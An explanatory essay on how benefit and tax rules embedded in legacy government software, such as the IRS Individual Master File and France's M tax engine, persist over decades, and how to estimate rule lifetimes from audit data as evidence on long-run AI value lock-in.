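# How long rules embedded in legacy software persist, as evidence on value lock-in

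## How policy gets into software, and why its persistence is cited as evidence on lock-in

Governments use computer programs to calculate benefits and taxes, and many of those programs are decades old. An *embedded rule* is a legal or policy rule that takes effect because a program carries it out. A *legacy system* is an old computer system that is still in use and is usually hard to change and costly to replace. The US Social Security Administration, for instance, determines who gets a retirement benefit, and how much, using 162 subsystems written in a programming language from 1959, according to *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

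Rules in legacy software can outlast the people who put them there, and sometimes the laws behind them. Their persistence is relevant to the study of *value lock-in*, a possible long-run future in which some set of values keeps control of how things go for a very long time, perhaps permanently. If software that nobody designed to last has kept rules in place for decades, AI systems might keep values in place for longer. The strength of this inference depends partly on how rules get into software.

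### From statute to payment

A hypothetical unemployment benefit might pay half of a worker's past weekly wage, up to $400 a week. Real benefits are similar: Massachusetts pays most claimants half of their average weekly wage under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 29*. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that most states replace roughly half of past wages, up to a weekly limit.

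The legislature picks the fraction, the cap and the broad class of people who qualify, but it leaves gaps, such as which past wage the fraction applies to. The agency's lawyers and policy staff fill these in by regulation, choosing which months count and what to do about someone with two employers. Analysts, often working for a contractor, then write a specification listing the inputs, calculations and outputs that the programmers are to build. Writing it requires policy decisions that never came up in the legislature, such as whether to hold the payment or pay on the worker's word when an employer's wage report is missing. Programmers turn the specification into code, operations staff run it, and caseworkers deal with the results, with varying power to overrule them.

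The division of labour varies. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that in Colorado, state programmers wrote the benefit policy into "decision tables", while a private vendor built the "rules engine" that applies the tables to each case.

Even a rule this simple leaves the programmer something to decide. The Massachusetts statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2006 Massachusetts Code* (2006), requires rounding down to a full dollar. Half of $701 is $350.50, so the worker gets $350. If the programmer uses ordinary rounding instead, the software pays $351 and in effect changes the rule.

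In 2005 Florida accepted benefit applications only through an online form, and the form's menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled those relatives to apply. Caseworkers could not override the menu, and the state agreed to fix it only after a legal challenge. Citron, a law professor, also describes a rule that programmers might be tempted to simplify. US food stamp law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of help, subject to six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, and the limit is much easier to code without them.

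In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn a passage of US bankruptcy law into a tool for lay users. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice. They were students on a short task, so the results can't be used to estimate the error rate at a benefits agency with a testing department. Their failure to notice is more worrying than the errors themselves, because people don't try to repeal a rule they don't know they made.

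In *Rules, Computation and Politics*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani studied French housing aid and sorted developers' unnoticed choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". They wrote their own simulation from the text of the law and interviewed the officials who draft it, but had no access to the official source code. Their study is therefore good evidence of where a programmer has to choose, but weaker evidence of what the agency's programmers chose.

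IT staff also influence policy. In Massachusetts, according to a legal-services worker whom Citron cites, IT specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Those policies were never coded, so a later audit of the code would not reveal them.

### COBOL, mainframes and the overnight run

The programming language in the Social Security example is COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language. Its commands resemble English, and it suits programs that read millions of records, calculate amounts of money and write the results back. Banks, insurers and government agencies adopted it early and kept adding to their existing programs. Fortune (2023) gave an estimate of 220 billion to 800 billion lines still in use, a range wide enough to suggest that no reliable count exists.

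Much of this code runs on mainframes, large central computers that organisations buy because they are reliable and can handle large volumes of work. It typically runs as *batch processing*. Claims and changes accumulate during the day, and overnight a scheduled series of programs processes the whole file, calculates what each person is due and produces the payments and letters. This is efficient, but a mistake in one night's run can affect every claimant by morning, so staff test changes at length and install them at set times.

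Policy is also embedded in legacy software written in languages other than COBOL. France computes its income tax with a program written in M, a language the tax authority designed for itself in 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the system as fragile and hard to maintain. Researchers had to reverse engineer the language before they could start to replace it.

### Changing the cap and changing the formula

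Here is the invented benefit as a program, with the cap *hardcoded*, that is, written into the program's text:

```
benefit = 0.50 * past_weekly_wage
if benefit > 400:
    benefit = 400
pay(benefit)
```

A worker who earned $700 a week gets $350. One who earned $900 gets $400 instead of $450.

Suppose the legislature raises the cap from $400 to $420. Changing a four-line program takes a minute, but in a real system the old figure probably also appears in the programs that print award letters, recover overpayments and forecast spending, and some of the 400s will mean something else. A programmer has to find the ones that represent the cap, keep the old figure for claims that began before the change, retest everything and install the new version between two overnight runs.

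The alternative is to make the cap a *parameter*, a value kept outside the program's logic:

```
cap = look_up("weekly_cap", claim_start_date)
benefit = 0.50 * past_weekly_wage
if benefit > cap:
    benefit = cap
pay(benefit)
```

The program now reads the cap from a table of dates and amounts. To raise it, an official adds a row with the new amount and its starting date, and a colleague checks the entry. Old claims keep the old cap automatically.

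The 0.50 is still hardcoded. Whoever wrote this version expected the cap to change but not the fraction. A programmer could move the fraction into the table too, but changing table entries can't produce a different kind of rule. If the legislature wants to add $25 for each child, the system needs to know how many children each claimant has, and neither the form nor the claimant's record has a field for that. The agency must change the form, the record, the calculation, the letters and the appeals procedure, and then decide how to treat existing claimants.

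Something like this happened in March 2020, when the US Congress wanted to top up state unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Forty-seven Republican senators voted to cap each person's total at their previous earnings. In the notation above, with a maximum top-up of $600, that is one line:

```
top_up = min(600, past_weekly_wage - benefit)
```

The Senate Republican Policy Committee reported that the states said they would need six to eight months to set it up, so Congress gave everyone a flat $600 a week. The worker in the example, who had earned $700 a week, would collect $950 a week for not working. The committee cited an estimate by University of Chicago researchers that 68 percent of eligible unemployed workers would receive more in benefits than they had lost in wages.

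Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) attributed the flat federal unemployment supplement to state mainframes that could not calculate different payments per worker, adding that more than half of states still relied on COBOL systems. That explanation can't be literally true, because ordinary state benefits already differed from worker to worker. More likely, the systems could not add a second individual calculation at short notice. Many states had needed separate payment systems even for a flat $25 increase in 2009. Either way, fixing the problem would have taken months, which was too long because the money had to go out that spring.

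Even a rule stored as a parameter can be slow to change, though a minister who blames the computer may have other reasons for leaving the rule alone. The Independent's *'Computer says no'* quotes Rishi Sunak, then Britain's finance minister, as saying in 2022, when prices were rising fast, that many benefit systems were built so that an increase "can only be done once a year", although an increase only changes a rate, which is about the simplest edit there is. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated that the older working-age benefits would take about two months to raise and that the state pension would be harder. Tetlow, in *IT constraints can shape policy design*, agreed that the constraints were real but noted that the newer Universal Credit system could change rates very quickly, and concluded that benefits stayed where they were mainly because Sunak preferred to spend the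 money elsewhere.

Alabama's unemployment insurance offers a small real-world comparison of changes to caps and formulas. *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws January 2006* (2006) lists the state's weekly benefit as 1/24 of average wages in the worker's two best quarters, up to $220. *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws July 2008* (2008) lists it as 1/26, up to $235. Because a quarter has thirteen weeks, the change cut the benefit from about 54 percent of the weekly wage to 50 percent. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) still lists 1/26, with a cap of $275. These three snapshots over twenty years show three caps and two formulas, which differ only in the divisor. This is consistent with the idea that parameters change more easily than logic, but equally consistent with a legislature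 that raises the cap because inflation erodes it and has no such reason to change the fraction.

### Three meanings of lock-in

*Path dependence* means that early choices shape later ones by making the alternatives harder to adopt. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as the stricter case, in which a past choice makes the alternatives effectively unavailable.

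*Technological lock-in* is the version economists know best, from Paul David's work on the QWERTY keyboard and Brian Arthur's on competing technologies. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. Each new user made the layout more attractive to the next, so an early lead could make it the standard whether or not it was the best layout. *Vendor lock-in* ties a customer to a single supplier by making it expensive to leave, which gives the supplier market power. Firms then tend to invest to win customers and charge them more later, a pattern that *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) extends to AI. Neither kind of lock-in need last. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that keyboard lock-in determines how fast people move to voice input, but not whether they do. *Some Simple Economics of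 AGI* (2026) goes further, predicting that AI agents will push switching costs toward zero by doing the migration and testing.

Value lock-in is different, and making it easier to switch would not solve it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman and published by Forethought, gives the most careful definition. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if, before it, powerful actors might have ended up with many different values, and after it, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside. This state may eventually end, but the paper uses the term only if it lasts at least millions of years. Under an earlier definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, lock-in occurs when key features of civilisation become almost impossible to change. The paper does not use that definition because it depends on who counts as able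 to make the change.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill points out that in some central cases the people in power *could* change things but won't. An agency with a cap hardcoded in its software often wants to change the rule but finds the work too expensive. Because a rule can persist for either reason, its age alone doesn't show whether people were unwilling or unable to change it.

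(A third usage is worth keeping separate. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, write of "AI lock-in" and mean that people who lean on AI lose the skills to do without it.)

### The inference, and what an estimate must answer

Legacy software is cited as evidence on value lock-in because ordinary programs have kept rules in force for decades without anyone intending it. Institutions are beginning to run on AI systems, which can hold far more of an institution's policy than benefits software does, and some of the people who control those systems may want their values to last. The inference is that AI systems may keep values in force for longer than old software has kept rules.

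Different sources make different parts of the argument. Diehl, in *Does the Star Trek Computer Run on COBOL?*, extrapolates the survival of old code into the far future, arguing that replacing working systems costs more than it brings in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that the constraints developers train into today's models may pass to their successors. Finnveden and colleagues instead base their much longer timescales on error-free copying and AI systems that enforce the chosen values.

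Legacy software is attractive as evidence on value lock-in because it provides a real record, and nobody has observed a value lock-in. A Canadian minister told parliament, in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, that three national benefit systems were between about 25 and over 60 years old and restricted the policies the government could implement. In 2025 Canada moved 7.4 million old-age pension clients to a new platform, and all of them continued to be paid, according to the Government of Canada's *HUMA Committee briefing binder* (2026). Such cases are hard to interpret, because whether the move counts as persistence depends on whether one is tracking the software or the pension.

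An estimate therefore has to answer several questions, and the order matters, because a mistake in an early answer spoils the later ones.

1. What has to survive? The $400 cap could move to a new machine, or into a new language, or give way to a different cap with the same purpose.
2. How long do such things last? Audits tend to list the oldest systems still running, which is a poor sample of everything that agencies ever built.
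3. How much of that lifetime is due to the software? A cap that the legislature never voted to change would have lasted just as long with clerks and paper forms.
4. What holds the rule in place: the cost of changing it, neglect, or somebody who wants it kept?
5. Does the code match the law? If it doesn't, the rule that has survived may be one that no legislature passed.
6. What removes embedded rules, and does it make a difference that AI can now translate old code?
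7. Which features of legacy systems do AI systems share, and which of those caused the persistence?
8. How far can a rate measured over decades stretch? Sixty years is less than one ten-thousandth of a million.

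## Deciding what has to survive: machine, code, rule or value

Suppose a state's unemployment system caps benefits at $400 a week, as it did thirty years ago. Since then the agency has bought new computers, and a contractor has rewritten the program in a newer language. The cap is thirty years old, the program might be five and the computers two. Anyone estimating how long embedded rules last has to decide which of these ages to measure before collecting data.

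Four things can persist separately: the machine and programming language, the code, the rule the code carries out, and the value behind the rule, meaning its purpose.

### A test for each

The test of whether the machine and language have survived is whether the original program would still run today without translation. The language can outlast the hardware, since an agency can replace its mainframe every few years and keep running the same COBOL.

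For the program text, survival is the fraction of original lines still in the current version. If programmers replace 5 percent of the lines each year at random, about 21 percent of the original is left after thirty years (0.95 to the power of 30), though people will still call it a thirty-year-old program. Real edits probably cluster in code that implements frequently changed laws, so the oldest surviving lines may mostly read files and sort records, and carry little policy.

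An estimator can test whether a rule survived a rewrite by running the same cases through the old and new programs and comparing the results. If a worker who earned $900 a week gets $400 from both programs, and the two also agree at every other wage, the cap has survived. If the new program pays $420, the result depends on whether a new amount counts as a new rule, which the estimator should decide in advance. Alabama's unemployment benefit had three caps and two divisors in three snapshots over twenty years. Its rule ended at least twice if a new amount counts as a new rule, but not at all if only a new kind of formula does.

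It is harder to tell whether a value has survived. The best evidence is what people did when the rule stopped serving its purpose. Suppose the legislature wanted to replace half of lost wages for most workers, and capping payments at $400 achieved this for everyone earning up to $800. If wages then double and the cap stays at $400, a worker who used to earn $800 now earns $1,600 and gets a quarter of it, so the rule has survived but serves its purpose less well. If the legislature raises the cap to $800, the old amount is gone but the rule serves its purpose as well as it did before.

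This test depends on what the rule was for, and people can disagree about that. Someone who thinks the cap existed to limit spending would say that the frozen $400 served its purpose better every year. Programs seldom record why a rule exists, so the estimator has to look in debates, committee reports and the history of amendments.

In a study of value lock-in, rules are more practical to track than values, because an outsider can often check when a rule began and when its results changed. Ideally one would track the values themselves, so inferring lasting values from lasting rules needs a separate argument. The ages of machines and code are the easiest to find but the least informative.

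### The Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File (IMF). Its programs take in returns and payments, post them to accounts, settle the accounts and determine whether to send a refund or a notice.

Sources give different start dates for the IRS master file. TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS, dates the file's programs to 1963 in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020). GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* (2023) describes the system both as 60 years old and as in use since 1970, while a GAO blog post says it was built in the late 1960s. The dates may refer to different things, such as the master file as a way of keeping records and the programs that now maintain it.

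Much of the IMF is written in assembly language, which is one step above the ones and zeros that a processor executes and is specific to one type of computer. The rest includes COBOL. TIGTA noted that a programmer can need years to understand the core programs' logic.

The IRS has been trying to replace its master file since the 1990s. A 1997 blueprint had the old and new systems running in parallel for up to a decade. By 2000 the agency considered this too cumbersome and risky. It planned instead to move taxpayers gradually into a new database, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), deleting their records from the master file as it went (Route Fifty, *IRS to upgrade file system gradually*, 2000). In 2003 the IRS expected to start the following spring with about 6 million people who filed the simplest form, though its commissioner already called the delays "disturbing" (Route Fifty, *CADE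 studies should provide IRS direction*, 2003).

By 2009 CADE had cost over $400 million and delivered about 15 percent of the intended capability, according to a summary of GAO's *Internal Revenue Service*. The IRS estimated that finishing would take until at least 2018 and possibly 2028. It stopped developing new functions for CADE. Route Fifty's *Stuck in the mud* (2010) reported that the agency instead upgraded the IMF, the old system CADE was meant to replace, to process the remaining returns faster.

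Its successor, CADE 2, was to arrive in phases in 2012, 2014 and at some later date, according to GAO's *Taxpayer Account Strategy* (2011). It added a modern database alongside the IMF but left the core logic in place. The phase planned for 2014 slipped to 2023, and the IRS revised the program's goals seven times between 2016 and 2019. GAO's *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021) adds that CADE 2's scope had shrunk from replacing the whole IMF to replacing its core functions. In June 2021 the IRS set 2030 as the date for fully retiring the IMF. It then shifted money to other needs, including a record backlog of paper, and suspended two projects that the retirement depended on. GAO concluded that the completion date was unknown.

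As of September 2024 the IRS again had a completion date, fiscal 2028, and had spent $2 billion on the effort, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). In March 2025 the IRS told GAO that it had paused its modernisation programs to reconsider its priorities, which left the effort without a date again.

The equipment changed a good deal over these decades. In 2003 the master file was still a magnetic tape system updated in weekly batches. By 2026 it ran every night on an IBM mainframe, according to a privacy assessment by the IRS (2026). The IRS moved its existing code onto modern platforms but left it in COBOL, according to a Federal News Network interview, *Perhaps you’ve heard about the IRS and its problems with modernizing*.

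Meanwhile, Congress kept changing the tax code, and the IRS kept rewriting the programs to match. John Koskinen, a former IRS commissioner, compared this to having to "fix your plane while in flight" in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024). The 2017 tax act required such extensive changes to the IMF that translating the system fell five months behind schedule.

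### Translating the core into Java

That translation best shows the difference between a program's text and its rules. In 2014 the IRS began building a tool to convert the assembly code automatically into Java, a widely used modern language. The tool checked its results byte by byte against the original. Three reviews advised against relying on it. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, warned that the tool would reproduce the old data structures and program design in Java that nobody could maintain, and would not adequately capture the business rules. IRS developers found the Java more complex than the original assembly code.

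In September 2017 the IRS decided not to run the automatically converted code, which would have carried over the old design along with the old rules. Its developers instead wrote new Java around events in a taxpayer's account, such as a payment or an adjustment, and used the converted code as a reference. The rewrite was supposed to carry over only the rules. TIGTA described the intent as "maintaining all current functionality and capabilities".

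The developers started with Runs 12 and 15, the two programs that post transactions, settle accounts and analyse them. In 2020 these held about 146,000 of the IMF's 961,000 lines of code. The only comparable private conversion that TIGTA could find covered 10,000 lines. The IRS had planned to switch over in January 2025 but decided to wait until after that year's filing season, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The new programs, J12 and J15, have been in production since mid-2025.

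The Java software that went live in 2025 still reflects a processing limit in the old system. The IMF needed two core programs because each could handle only one account, and one section of that account, at a time. Java can hold the whole account in memory, so the split is no longer necessary, but J12 and J15 are still separate programs. The IRS (2024) notes that it could merge them later.

The amount of assembly code left is hard to establish. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan*, from 2026, lists Runs 6 to 11, which prepare transactions for posting, as converted to Java and in production, but it also lists Runs 2 to 11 as still to move from assembly. Perhaps the converted runs need further work. Either way, Runs 2 to 5 remained, and work on the runs that finalise accounts had not begun. By the 2020 line count, J12 and J15 replaced about 15 percent of the IMF, though it was the most difficult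 15 percent. The plan conflicts with Moore and DelBene (2025), two members of Congress, who wrote that a Treasury briefing had described the IRS as abandoning the modernisation of its source code.

### How old is it?

In 2026 the IMF has several ages at once.

| What has to last | Test | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and language | Would the original program still run without translation? | Up to 63 years for the assembly programs, about one year for J12 and J15 |
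| Program text | How many of the original lines are left? | Unknown for the assembly code, at most about eight years for the Java in J12 and J15 |
| Rule | Do the same facts produce the same tax, refund or notice? | Different for each rule, from this year's changes to provisions older than the system |
| Value | When the rule stopped serving its purpose, did people repair it? | No single date, and some purposes are older than computers |

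The most common mistake is to treat a system's age as the age of its rules, which is easy to do because auditors report the system's age and nobody publishes the date each rule inside it was introduced. The statement "A 60-year-old system calculates your refund" is mainly evidence that the IRS found it easier to keep editing old programs than to replace them, rather than evidence about tax policy from the 1960s. The IRS's definition of "legacy" adds to the confusion because an application qualifies if it is at least 25 years old or uses an obsolete language, so a program written in COBOL last year to carry out a new law would count.

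The opposite mistake is to treat a new platform as a new rule, for example by recording the rules in two assembly programs as having ended in 2025 because J12 and J15 replaced those programs that year. The IRS intended the replacement to preserve the rules. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) says that for the project to succeed, the new engine's outputs must match those of the system it replaces. Engineers call this kind of replacement a *behaviour-preserving migration*.

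To check that the Java programs matched the assembly programs, the IRS compared their output files and sorted the discrepancies into three groups. Some were faults in the Java, and others were problems with the logic or data in the old IMF. The IRS labelled the third group "acceptable differences" and left them alone, provided tests showed that they did not harm other systems.

The IRS required a complete match, but there is less evidence that it achieved one. The project was supposed to finish 38 processing cycles without a defect before the IRS ran the two systems in parallel. It could not do so in time, and the chief information officer allowed parallel running to begin in April 2024 while developers were still fixing defects. TIGTA finished its audit before the new engine went live, so the audit does not show how close the IRS came to a complete match. I still expect that nearly all of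 the rules carried over, because a large discrepancy in refunds would be hard to miss.

Each mistake distorts the estimate of how long a rule lasts. Take a rule that Congress enacted in 2017 and has not changed since. Run 12 began applying it in 2018, and J12 took over in 2025. By 2026 the rule has lasted eight years and is still in force. A researcher who uses the age of the system records 63 years, nearly eight times the true figure. One who treats the new engine as a new rule records one rule that ended after seven years and another that is one year old.

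Two errors would together make replacing software look far more effective at removing old rules than it is. The first is treating a system's age as the age of its rules, which overstates how long rules last, mostly at agencies that have never replaced their software. The second is counting a migration as the end of a rule, which understates how long rules last at agencies that have replaced it. Because both errors skew the comparison in the same direction, a large sample won't cancel them out.

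A new platform can still change some rules. When the master file moved from weekly to daily processing, taxpayers' accounts began to update sooner. The weekly interval was itself an embedded rule, because it came from the system's design, and it ended when that design changed. Only testing each rule can show whether it survives a change of platform.

### The French tax engine

When Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko published *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), the programming language used for France's income tax rules was thirty years old, but many of the rules were much younger. The French tax authority, the DGFiP, designed the language, called M, in 1990, and officials update the rules every year to follow the law. Before a computer can run the rules, a compiler translates about 90,000 lines of M into 535,000 lines of C, an older general-purpose language.

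They set out to build a new compiler that would give the same answers as the old one. They spent over a year working out what M programs did. At first they typed invented households into the government's online tax simulator and adjusted their model of the language until the results agreed. Later the DGFiP let them read the compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took nothing away.

One thing they found was an unusual way of rounding. A standard method for positive numbers is to add 0.5 and drop the decimals. The old system added 0.50005. For an amount of 10.49996, standard rounding gives 10 and the French system gives 11:

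```
standard:  floor(10.49996 + 0.5)     = 10
French:    floor(10.49996 + 0.50005) = 11
```

This rounding rule will hardly ever affect anyone's tax, but it is interesting because it is in the compiler. The M code specifies only that a number should be rounded, not how. A team that copied every line of M faithfully and wrote its own compiler could have changed the rule without noticing. The rule would survive only if the language did, or if somebody found the rule and copied it, as Merigoux and colleagues did.

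The researchers also found a workaround that had long outlasted the reform it was written for. The DGFiP wanted to calculate each household's tax twice, with slightly different settings, so that taxpayers could see the effect of the reform. M could not do this, and the authority lacked the expertise to extend the language, so in 1995 it wrote the extra logic in C. That code later handled other special cases too, and by 2020 it had reached 35,000 lines. The DGFiP kept it secret for fear of security flaws, so outsiders could not reproduce the full calculation.

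The new version kept the M rules but replaced nearly everything around them. It used a new compiler, and a small companion language, M++, replaced the C code. Its results matched the old system's on every test, and the DGFiP approved the new compiler as a replacement. The French income tax therefore survived, by the test for rules, the loss of its compiler and 35,000 lines of code.

The tax program has more than 27,000 variables. The researchers had 476 usable test cases, which DGFiP lawyers had written by hand, and generated another 1,267 by varying them. They judged that the official cases covered a limited range of households, and the DGFiP had not given them the tests for tax adjusted after an audit. Perfect agreement on these cases is good evidence that the common rules survived, but much weaker evidence that rare ones did. Many of the official tests were also for earlier editions of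 the tax code and described situations that current law would reject, so some tests had lasted longer than the rules they checked.

The paper says little about values, but it includes a simplified rule that shows why program text is a poor guide to them. Rewritten in the notation used earlier, it is:

```
if children > 2:
    tax_break = max(minimum, 0.20 * tax_owed)
else:
    tax_break = minimum
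```

The rule's apparent purpose is to favour larger families. Suppose the minimum is €500 and a family owes €4,000. With three children it gets €800 off, and with two it gets €500. If parliament extends the better treatment to families with two children, the rule has changed and its purpose has arguably grown stronger. If parliament instead raises the minimum to €1,000, both families get €1,000. The line of code about family size is unchanged and still runs for every household, but it now helps only families who owe more than €5,000. Someone comparing the old and new programs would see that one number had changed, but not that most of the preference for larger families had gone.

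Changing the platform may also affect how long rules last. *Programming Languages and Law* argues that the new language lets people understand and debate French tax law in new ways. If so, a migration that preserved every rule at launch could still make those rules easier to challenge later.

An estimate of how long rules last should therefore treat each rule as a separate entry in the data. Each entry needs the date the rule first took effect and the date its results last changed, and researchers should decide beforehand whether a new amount counts as a change. Moves to a new machine or programming language belong in a separate column. If only the system's age is known, the rule's age should be recorded as "unknown".

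## Estimating lifetimes from audits and inventories

Most public data on the ages of government systems comes from auditors, who collect it to find systems that agencies should replace. They have no reason to draw a random sample and don't claim to. Anyone estimating lifetimes from their figures first needs to know how the auditors chose the systems, because that choice can affect the estimate more than any later calculation.

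### Three reviews of US federal systems

In 2016 GAO asked the twelve agencies with the largest planned IT spending for their three oldest systems. Three years later it asked 24 agencies which systems most needed modernising. They named 65, and GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) scored these and selected the top ten. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) repeated the exercise and selected 11 of 69 systems.

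| Group | Basis of selection | Ages in years | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, seven highlighted systems | At least 30 years old, with obsolete hardware or software | 31 to 56 | 53 |
| 2019, all 65 | Agencies' own nominations | 5 to 55 | 21 |
| 2019, top ten | Highest scores among the 65 | 11 to 51 | 34.5 |
| 2025, top 11 | Highest scores among the 69 | 23 to 60 | 41 |

The scoring alone raised the median from 21 to 34.5. In 2019 GAO gave ten points to any system from before 1970 and none to those from the 2010s. It added five points for an outdated programming language and up to five for old hardware. Even the median of 21 is probably too high for federal systems in general, since an agency asked for its three worst systems is unlikely to name a new one.

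The rise from 34.5 to 41 is weak evidence that federal systems are getting older. Four of the 11 systems on the 2025 list were also in the 2019 review and had aged since then, while systems that agencies had replaced in the meantime had dropped out. Kevin Walsh, who directs this work, explained in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that "if they were already done, they wouldn't be on the list." There may be many such systems, since in 2019 the agencies gave GAO 94 examples of successful modernisations from the previous five years.

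The ages are uncertain, because agencies report them and GAO warns that parts of a system may be newer than the reported age. In 2016 the tax agency's Business Master File, which holds business taxpayers' accounts, was reported to be about 56 years old. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies it as the unnamed 59-year-old system on the 2025 list. If that is correct, the two reported ages are inconsistent by about six years. An error of that size matters little for a system this old, but it would be too large for a study that dates individual rules.

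### Hazard rate and half-life

A system's age shows only how long it has been in use so far. Estimating how long systems last requires following a group of them and counting how many are retired.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something which has lasted so far ends. The *half-life* is the time in which half of a group ends. If the hazard rate is the same every year, each can be calculated from the other:

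```
share surviving after t years:   S = exp(-h * t)
hazard rate:                     h = -ln(S) / t
half-life:                       ln(2) / h = 0.693 / h
```

A hazard rate of 10 percent a year gives a half-life of about 7 years, and 1 percent gives about 69.

The ten systems from June 2019 are the closest thing in the federal reviews to a group tracked over time. GAO reports that agencies had finished modernising three of them by February 2025, 5.7 years later.

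```
S = 7 / 10 = 0.70
h = -ln(0.70) / 5.7 = 0.063, about 6 percent a year
half-life = 0.693 / 0.063 = 11 years
```

Ten systems are too few for a useful estimate of the half-life. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from just under 4 years to 57 years. With a half-life of 57 years, each system would have had about a 7 percent chance of being finished in the period, and the chance of three or more of the ten being finished would have been 2.5 percent. With a half-life of just under 4 years, each system would have had about a 65 percent chance of being finished, and the chance of seven or more remaining would have been 2.5 percent. After twenty years, a half-life of 4 years would leave 3 percent of the systems, and a half-life of 57 years would leave 78 percent.

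The result also depends on what counts as an ending. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* lists the Defense Department, the Office of Personnel Management and the Small Business Administration as the agencies that finished. The Defense Department planned to move its system to a cloud service first and convert the COBOL later, "as funding allows". If the COBOL is still there, the program has survived on a different machine. Counting two endings instead of three raises the half-life from 11 years to about 18.

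For a study of embedded rules, it matters more that the 11-year figure comes entirely from systems that, as far as their descriptions show, don't decide anybody's tax or benefits. Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, describes one of the three finished systems as supporting aircraft maintenance, another as controlling access to applications, and the third as a set of hardware, software and services that supported other applications. The system holding taxpayer data and the group of systems holding data on Social Security beneficiaries were both among the seven still unfinished.

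GAO's selection and follow-up also bias the estimate, in opposite directions. In its second round of scoring, GAO gave five points to any system whose agency had no plan to modernise it. This favours systems that will last, which makes the estimated half-life too long. GAO also told eight of the ten agencies to write better plans and then checked whether they had. This may have led some agencies to modernise sooner, which would make the estimate too short. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

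There is good reason to count an ending only once it has happened, since the planned completion date for the Individual Master File moved repeatedly. In February 2025, agencies expected to finish four of the remaining seven systems within a few years. If all four were done by mid-2028, three of the ten would be left after nine years, and the estimated half-life would fall to about 5 years.

### Lifetimes that have not ended

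Averaging the lifetimes of only the finished systems, instead of estimating a hazard rate, would understate how long the systems last. The three finished systems were 14, 17 and 34 years old in 2019, so even if they all finished in February 2025, their average lifetime was only about 27 years. The other seven averaged 42 years old by then and were still running.

This problem is called *censoring*: a full lifetime is unknown because the thing is still in use when somebody looks. Leaving out censored systems makes lifetimes look too short, because the long ones are the least likely to have finished. The usual remedy is to count the time for which each system was under observation, whether or not it ended:

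```
hazard rate = number of endings / total years of observation
```

If the three modernisations finished halfway through the period on average, the total observation time is about 48 years, with 5.7 years for each of the seven survivors and an average of 2.85 for the other three. Three endings in 48 years is again about 6 percent a year.

For a system that enters a study late, observation has to start on the day it enters, so the years before 2019 should be left out even though the systems' ages are known. GAO could only pick systems that had survived until 2019, so none of the ten could have ended earlier. Other systems built in the same decades did end before then, but they are missing from both the endings and the years. The ten systems had run for 321 years in total by 2019. Including those years would wrongly give three endings in about 370 years, a hazard rate of 0.8 percent and a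 half-life of 85 years.

The ages of the ten systems also weakly suggest that the hazard rate changes with age. The three finished systems were the second, third and fifth youngest. If age made no difference, their ranks would add up to 10 or less about 9 percent of the time. Perhaps young systems are easier to replace, or perhaps the old ones have lasted because they do the hardest jobs. If the pattern is real, a single half-life for the whole group overestimates how long the young systems will last and underestimates it for the old ones.

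### Why a snapshot favours long lives

*Length bias* is the over-representation of long-lived things in any snapshot of what is in use. If an agency builds two systems every year, one that lasts 5 years and one that lasts 45, the average lifetime of what it builds is 25 years. But an auditor who visits on any given day finds 5 short-lived systems and 45 long-lived ones, with an average lifetime of 41 years.

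For an agency that builds at a steady rate, the general formula is:

```
average lifetime of systems in use = m + v / m

m = average lifetime of everything built
v = variance of those lifetimes
```

In the example, *m* is 25 and *v* is 400, so the snapshot average is 25 + 400/25, or 41. The bias disappears only if every system lasts equally long. Under a constant hazard rate, it doubles the average.

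The auditor in this example at least saw everything in use. Asking for the three oldest systems, as GAO did in 2016, adds a much stronger bias, because the oldest item in a large collection can be very old even if the typical item isn't. The IRS has around 700 systems, and Walsh put the oldest of its legacy applications at 64 years. If the agency had always built systems at the same pace and they had a half-life of only 7 years, we would still expect about one of the 700 to be that old. A single 64-year-old system is therefore compatible with a wide range of half-lives.

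### State unemployment systems

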